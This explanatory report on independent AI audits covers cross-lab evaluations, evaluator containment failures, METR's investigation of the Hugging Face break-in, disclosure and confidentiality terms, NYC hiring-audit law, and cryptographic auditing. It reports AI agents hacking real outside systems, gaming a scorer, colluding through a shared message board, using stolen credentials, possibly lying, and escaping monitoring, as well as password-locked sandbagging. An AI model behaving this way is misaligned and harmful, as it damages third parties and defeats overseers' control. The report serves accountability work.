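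Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks, more readily than Anthropic expected. A simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models and found that they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of made-up facts, and that they were less resistant than OpenAI's reasoning models to some attempts to talk them out of their safety training.

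OpenAI said most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified matched problems it was already working on. The clearest additions were tests of less conventional behaviour, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said working together can "help surface blind-spots in our methods".

The second assessor also introduced errors of its own. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear tool-use mistakes that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of conversations. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude seemed easier to manipulate than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. When two assessors disagree, the second may have found something the first missed, or it may just be less familiar with the system.

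Two teams can estimate how many faults they have both missed by working separately and then comparing lists. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds ten faults in a system, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all faults, its eight imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Teams with similar methods will find more of the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. The method also doesn't work when both teams find nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted broad impressions of each other's models and did not attempt such an estimate.

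### When the evaluator's own test goes wrong

In the summer of 2026, several evaluators lost control of their tests. Most of the known cases involve Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking skills of AI models for their developers. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise in which its models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

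The public learned about these cases one company at a time. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents within days, and OpenAI followed on August 4. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that by August 6 Meta had confirmed that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation, and that Meta blamed its evaluation partner. Google was the last to disclose its cases, in September.

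Irregular was slow to say how far the problem went. On August 7 it declined to say whether the error had affected other clients, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). If Constantin's dates are right, it had already told Google. Irregular published a review of the failure on August 14, but Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that the review gave no total number of incidents. In November its chief executive said that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured and that the firm had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report.

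The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test that began on July 25, but did not specify how they could use it. It later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case reused an access token that another company's model had left exposed online. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

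These failures are direct evidence of how well the evaluators control their own tests, and weaker evidence of how well they find faults. The two are connected, because a report on a model in a sealed network is wrong if the network was open. Ranking evaluators by the number of incidents they have disclosed would be a mistake, because the institute had monitoring that caught the problem in three days, while an evaluator with no monitoring might have nothing to report.

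Such failures can also be hard to spot. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. A random check of a thousand runs would very probably have missed all three. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until someone told them. The column recommends that evaluators record the exact configuration of every test, so that a client can find out months later whether an error affected its results.

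### What the tests cost and who could order them

None of these sources gives a full price, but several report the time or work involved.

| Test | What one example took | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, human auditors | 240 person-hours for five models, plus the work of making them | A developer, or an accreditor using openly available models |
| Planted faults, automated auditor | Up to 25,000 tokens of the auditor's own output per investigation | Anyone with suitable test models |
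| Repeated automated attacks | 5.5 to 21 hours per 100 runs | Anyone with permission to attack the system |
| Second assessor | Over a month, at two companies | Developers, or customers and insurers if the model is public |
| Review after a failure | A search through 141,000 runs | Anyone with a right to the records |

A developer can best plant a fault in its own model, since nobody else can alter an unreleased system. But a developer that wants a clean report has no reason to pay to learn that its auditor is careless, and it could warn a favoured auditor that a test was coming. An accreditor could give the same secret set of models to every auditor and spread the cost of making them. An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to want accurate assessments, and could require a second one before it covers an expensive system.

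Customers could afford some of this testing if they split the cost. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the 240 hours in the sandbagging game would cost $48,000, or $960 each for fifty hospitals, not counting the cost of making the models. The auditors would still have to agree to take part. Unravelling might push them to, because auditors with high scores would want to publish their results.

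## What is published about AI audits, and whether publication helps

The public usually learns about an AI audit from the developer, though an auditor with good results may want to publish them. With each major model, developers generally publish a system card, a report on what the model can do and how they tested it. If outsiders also tested the model, the system card is the most likely place to read about their tests.

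### What developers disclose about outside tests

Brundage and colleagues reviewed these disclosures as they stood in December 2025 and called them "sparse and inconsistent". System cards often mention outside testers only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Some name the testers, and evaluators such as METR and Irregular have sometimes published more about their own tests. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside assessments without naming who did them, so readers cannot ask the assessor what it did or look up its record with other clients. The contracts are usually confidential, so readers seldom know whether the evaluator was free to publish a bad result.

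Brundage and colleagues agree that some details should stay secret, but they think legitimate secrecy explains only part of what is missing. They also cite analyses finding that reporting quality has declined over time. Their review relies partly on their own experience, and several of them work for evaluators, which would gain from a bigger market for audits.

Outside testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before a model's launch. The access periods published for single tests are even shorter. For example, SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues add that developers sometimes update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. The evaluator may then not know exactly which model it tested.

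In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its internal models and safeguards. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information and choose which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will have "deep access", a term nobody has defined. Because the four assessors have different terms, their assessments will be hard to compare even if all of them publish.

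Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models assesses disclosure more systematically, with a transparency index that gives developers one point for each adequate disclosure on a long list of questions. In the center's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI earned one point across the first 28 questions, which deal with training data and computing resources. It earned that point for explaining how website owners can block its data-collecting software. It got no point on whether any financially independent outsider had direct access to the training data, which means OpenAI disclosed no such access, though someone may still have had it.

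The index measures openness, which is only loosely related to good practice. For instance, a developer can earn the point on the pay and working conditions of the people who produce training data by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. A hospital could reasonably prefer a developer with a high score, but mainly because the hospital would have more information to check.

### An investigation that lists its own weaknesses

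In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

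These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The report also gives much of the information that system cards tend to leave out:

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Who did the work? | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research |
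| How long did they have? | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| Who paid? | OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Who set the questions? | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven, and OpenAI had asked for one of them |
| What did they examine? | The messages, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning |
| What did they leave out? | The safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's planned fixes |
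| Who could cut the report? | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

Six days is a short time to investigate an incident of this size. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner.

The original plan allowed only two days. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To see how much was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It estimated that the agents in its records had produced well over 95% of the relevant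 activity on the board.

On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a basic mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised the work of hundreds of others. METR had no right to the extra visits, so it could fix the error only because OpenAI invited it back.

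METR's most serious admission is that its investigators relied heavily on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, because most transcripts were too long for people to read. The model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The assistants wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, but did not make clear that the act was malicious. METR could not rule out that some of the assistants had lied.

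Readers can use these admissions to decide which findings to trust. The message count is based mainly on a copy of the message board. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on summaries written by a model, and METR says these often adopted the point of view of the agent they described.

In a footnote, METR adds that it knew while drafting that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but the absence of a criticism in this report is still weaker evidence than the presence of one. METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure, since most auditors who depend on a client's goodwill presumably feel it too and don't mention it.

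*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR's report. METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims, but a casual reader could easily assume that two reports published on the same day confirm each other. On the forum LessWrong, where METR's report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. Publishing the terms lets critics point this out, but it doesn't stop a developer from doing it.

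### A law that made employers publish

METR and OpenAI could have kept all of this private. New York City has made publication compulsory for a simpler kind of audit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

The audits centre on the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio still complies.

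In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 employers, those without a report, broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and truthfully reach opposite answers about whether the law applies. Each decides for itself, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did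 not apply to them. An employer with no report might also use no such tool, have an audit under way, or have hidden the report somewhere the students did not look. Some employers stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

Unravelling fails in this situation because readers don't know who has a report to withhold. Suppose half of all hiring tools are fair and half are biased, and that no employer with a biased tool publishes its audit. If 90% of employers with fair tools published theirs, an employer's silence would raise the chance that its tool was biased from 50% to 91%. If only 10% published, silence would raise it to just 53%. Wright and colleagues found reports from about 5% of employers, so an applicant who finds no report learns almost nothing about whether the tool is biased.

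### Audits that nobody posted

Employers have a good reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. A lawyer could sensibly advise a client to pay for the audit and read it, but not publish it.

Some employers seem to have done this. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said that clients with tools covered by the law had paid for audits and declined to post them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, though Wright and colleagues could not establish why. This evidence is what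 one would expect if employers systematically hid bad audits, but it does not prove that they did.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because a single audit can list dozens of ratios. If nine in 386 ratios are low, an audit with 30 independent ratios has about a 50% chance of including at least one low ratio.

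### What outsiders found in the published reports

Publishing audits can let outsiders find serious faults in them, as Gerchick and colleagues did without special access. At least one audit had tested a tool on scores from a random-number generator. Others used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Some reports gave selection rates that did not match the applicant numbers in the same table. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result.

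Missing data was the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 45 out of 120, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever a report disclosed the number of missing applicants. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Even when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%.

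Six researchers spent hundreds of hours making these discoveries, partly because the city keeps no central collection of the reports. Some employers or auditors erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. This makes it hard to compare auditors year after year, as the regulator's staff did in Gujarat.

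New York City officials did not read the audit reports closely either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, a serious fault because enforcement depends on complaints. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

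### Who benefits from publication

On this evidence, publication helps experts who have time to read the audits, who can then catch a careless auditor without waiting for someone to be harmed. If a hospital association hired one such expert to read every published audit of medical AI systems, all its members could use that expert's findings.

Publication is much less useful to people without expertise. The New York students visited 17 to 19 pages in a typical unsuccessful search. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 different reports they found explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. A hospital's purchasing committee would have a similar problem with a long red-team report.

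A published audit can even leave such readers worse off. Gerchick and colleagues quote a software vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. The public version of the audit left out how many applicants were in each group and whether any data was missing. Someone who had never heard of the audit would rightly have been more suspicious.

Publishing the test itself creates another problem, because developers can then prepare for it. A hiring-tool vendor that knows about the 0.8 threshold can choose data that puts its tool just above the threshold. An AI developer can train a model on published test questions, even by accident. Keeping the questions private only partly prevents this, since Brundage and colleagues report that developers often refuse to promise not to train on data from an outside evaluation. An auditor may therefore do better to publish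 its methods and results in full but hold back some questions for the next test.

Selective release is probably the worst of these problems for AI safety audits, but in one respect it is easier to solve than in New York, where nobody knows how many employers use a covered hiring tool. The companies that sell the leading AI models are well known. If these companies had to enter every assessment in a public register before the work started, readers could see which reports were missing.

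### Better descriptions and better audits

Reporting standards list what a report must contain. STREAM, which researchers proposed in 2025, covers how developers describe tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. SecureBio disclosed its shortened test of Astra under a different voluntary standard, so these standards can give readers facts they would otherwise lack.

A reporting standard might also improve the audits themselves, since few firms would want to disclose that they had reworded ten attacks thirty times. But an auditor whose clients only want a clean result can fill in every field truthfully without changing how it conducts audits.

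Local Law 144 is a partial test of this, because the city's rules specify which numbers an audit has to report. The reported numbers were still inconsistent. An impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also left harder choices to the auditors, who could decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

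There is little sign that the audits improved with practice. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, and almost all of the later reports used the same auditor and the same type of data as the year before. The sample is small, however, and those auditors had not yet faced much public criticism. The New York record therefore supports the claim that a reporting rule gives readers more information, but it doesn't show whether the rule makes auditors more thorough. Researchers could test that more directly by requiring a random half of a group of auditors to follow a reporting standard, giving all of them the same models with planted faults, and counting how many faults each half found.

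## How confidentiality limits checking, and ways to reduce the limit

Confidentiality limits both what an auditor may see during an audit and what they may tell others afterwards. These limits can differ a lot. For example, when METR and Redwood attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, they could read internal code but published only a summary.

### What the auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) explains that an auditor with only black-box access sees how the model answered some questions, which is a weak basis for predicting its other answers. The auditor also can't study the parts of the system separately, and so may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Outputs alone give little evidence of what caused a fault or how to fix it.

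Some faults are nearly impossible to detect from outside. The sandbagging models in the auditing game performed properly on certain tests only when the prompt contained a password. A password of eight random letters and digits has about 218 trillion possibilities, so an auditor trying a million a day would need about 300,000 years on average to find it.

An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or train the model further to see whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. This access doesn't guarantee a better audit. In AuditBench, the auditing agent did worse with one white-box tool than with ordinary chat.

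Casper and co-authors use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. An auditor can use these to decide where to look. If the training data for the hospital's discharge system contained no patient taking both dangerous drugs, a red team that knew this could test that combination on the first day.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that even full access to the finished model may come too late. A model might start scheming halfway through training and learn to hide it before the end. Testers can then catch it only if it misbehaves visibly or its reasoning is still readable. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), inspect the training data and review a log of the developer's decisions.

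The log matters because an auditor who sees only the final model can't tell how many times the developer retrained it in response to warning signs. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the reasoning will look fine whether or not the model has improved.

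Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to gain from demand for them. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access, or how much of this corrective training is too much. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the case for looking earlier with a recent example, pointing out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before there was a final checkpoint to test.

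### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers have real trade secrets, which Apollo Research divides by how easily they can leak. Training data is valuable only in bulk, so a developer can let an auditor analyse it on the developer's own computers and limit how much data leaves them. The same protection works for a model's raw reasoning, which competitors could use in large quantities to train a copy. But a clever training method may fit into two sentences, which an auditor can't forget after reading them. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo notes that financial auditors already see secret company accounts and chip factories handle designs from competing customers.

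Security is another good reason for confidentiality. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Publishing the details before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. Some findings are dangerous in themselves. Nobody should publish the best proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because that proof is the help the model gave.

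Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, administers its AILuminate safety test privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them.

Information can be both confidential and embarrassing to the developer. For example, a transcript in which an unreleased model deceives its supervisors is confidential because the model is unreleased, and it also makes the developer look bad. A developer that cuts the transcript from a report can truthfully say it is confidential, and outsiders can't tell whether that was the real reason for cutting it.

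### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI published parts of its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay every tester, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

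In the excerpts, confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by that clause would need permission even to disclose what the agreement restricts it from saying. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

Another excerpt treats anything a tester discovers by using a "non-public model" as confidential, and defines such a model as one that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. This ground for secrecy no longer applies once a model is released, so the rule makes it easier to publish results about a model that did well and was released than about one that did so badly that OpenAI cancelled its release. OpenAI may still approve publication, and it cites reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that it approved.

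### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research lab that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

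| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
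| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Findings, except results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's four-month engagement is the longest with a stated length. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send a team of six. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second pilot of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access to models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

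METR can set its own priorities within its assigned training run, OpenAI's largest use so far of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model when it succeeds at a task). METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

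The four also differ in their financial ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may still be useful to OpenAI, but these ties give outsiders less reason to treat Goodfire as a check on the company.

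### Who may talk, and what the auditor may repeat

Apollo's terms are the most detailed and in some ways improve on the 2025 excerpts. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable.

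Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them, which it calls "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood did not have this right in the summer. The right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion. They still can't see the evidence, so they have to trust Apollo's judgement.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitor for a week in August. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

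A company's refusal to attest to a fact is some evidence that the fact is damaging, but the evidence is weaker if the company often refuses for harmless facts too. Suppose OpenAI would refuse to attest to 80% of damaging facts and 20% of harmless ones, and a reader initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely. After a refusal, the chance that the fact is damaging rises to 80%. If OpenAI instead refused for 60% of harmless facts, the chance would rise only to 57%.

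An attestation, by contrast, can look like an audit finding even though only the company being audited vouches for it. A hospital reading a report that contains attestations should treat them as the developer's claims.

### The dispute over access

The harshest critics include three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes him calling Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody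 had a good answer.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that was fair. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how it dealt with auditors. Either way, Mowshowitz is probably right that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking freely to an assessor.

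The rules about staff make this worse. Apollo can suggest people for OpenAI's list of approved employees, but if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot quietly report a problem through the embedded assessors. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

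Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He and several other critics still think the company chose credible partners and that the work is worth doing. Their main complaint is that the pilots fall short of what was promised.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors could have that technical access and still have limited access to employees.

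By early December, Apollo was complaining about the scope too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that holds, Apollo can hardly answer one of its four original questions, whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The public knows about this disagreement partly because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the limits on its work.

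Anthropic promised employee-level access before OpenAI did, and Altman made his pledge in response. OpenAI's experience suggests what to look for in Anthropic's arrangement with evaluators from Faculty. A promise of "employee-level" access is mainly tested when an evaluator wants to interview someone the company didn't suggest, or to publish a fact the company would rather keep private.

### Reading the secrets on site

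The simplest technical remedy is to have the auditor examine confidential material on the company's premises. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. An auditor working this way can read code and analyse large datasets but take away only approved notes.

This works well for secrets that are valuable in bulk, but much less well for secrets that can be told in two sentences. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking what they learn to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR had trouble with AI summaries of the Hugging Face transcripts, which is a reason to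 be careful about relying on such summaries.

On-site work is labor-intensive. Six people working for four months spend roughly 4,000 hours, which costs about $800,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. Working on site also doesn't by itself change what the auditor may disclose. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer's board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. A regulator who has read both can at least notice if the short version is misleading.

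Apollo suggests a cheaper method, in which the auditor never sees the training data. The auditor sends the developer instructions for an AI grader, and the developer runs the grader over the data and reports the scores. But the auditor then has to trust that the developer ran the grader on the real data. Cryptographers and chip makers have worked on that problem for years and have two kinds of answer.

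### Running a test inside a sealed processor

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer's processor and memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The method works because the hardware can prove which program is running inside. An audit would go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the test questions, scores the answers and releases only the scores. Both can inspect the program.
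2. They compute the program's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The processor loads the program into the enclave, measures its hash and signs the result with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. This signed statement is the hardware attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and sends in the model's weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test questions.
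5. The program runs the test. The enclave then releases the scores, with the hashes of the weights and the questions, and signs the whole package.

The developer never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and anyone can check the signature. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype and ran ordinary safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a family of Meta models whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The leading developers don't publish their models' sizes, but those models are almost certainly much larger.

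Computing time need not be a serious obstacle for a short test. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer, and the chip's security can be broken. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted the keys that some Intel processors used to sign their attestations. An attacker could have used those keys to sign a false attestation. The risk is greater if the machine is in the developer's building, because the party being audited then has physical control of it. A machine at a neutral site would be safer, but the developer would have to be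 willing to send its weights there.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party use mathematics, rather than a trusted chip, to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Here, the statement is that a particular secret model gave particular results on a particular test.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Nobody can read the weights from it, and the developer can't swap them later without anyone noticing. The developer then runs the test privately, turns every step of the calculation into equations that hold only if the step was done correctly, and uses these equations to produce a short proof. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment in far less time than it took to make.

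*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), extends this to training. In their system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to both the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask about either, such as whether the data contains a certain copyrighted picture, and get an answer with a proof. ZkAudit keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are tiny compared with a modern language model.

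Proofs about larger models are possible but slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one complete calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If each of the hospital's 300 attacks needed 15 minutes, the proofs would take 75 hours on one such machine, which is manageable. At the same speed, a test of 100,000 queries would take almost three years, and a larger model would take longer. Many machines could share the work, but for now enclaves look far more practical for large models.

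### What a proof leaves open

Both methods would stop an auditor or developer from making up results. That would have greatly improved the audits in Gujarat, where auditors apparently invented readings. But running a shallow test in an enclave does not make it more thorough. If the hospital's red team reworded ten attacks thirty times each, the package would accurately certify that 300 attacks had failed, although only ten were distinct.

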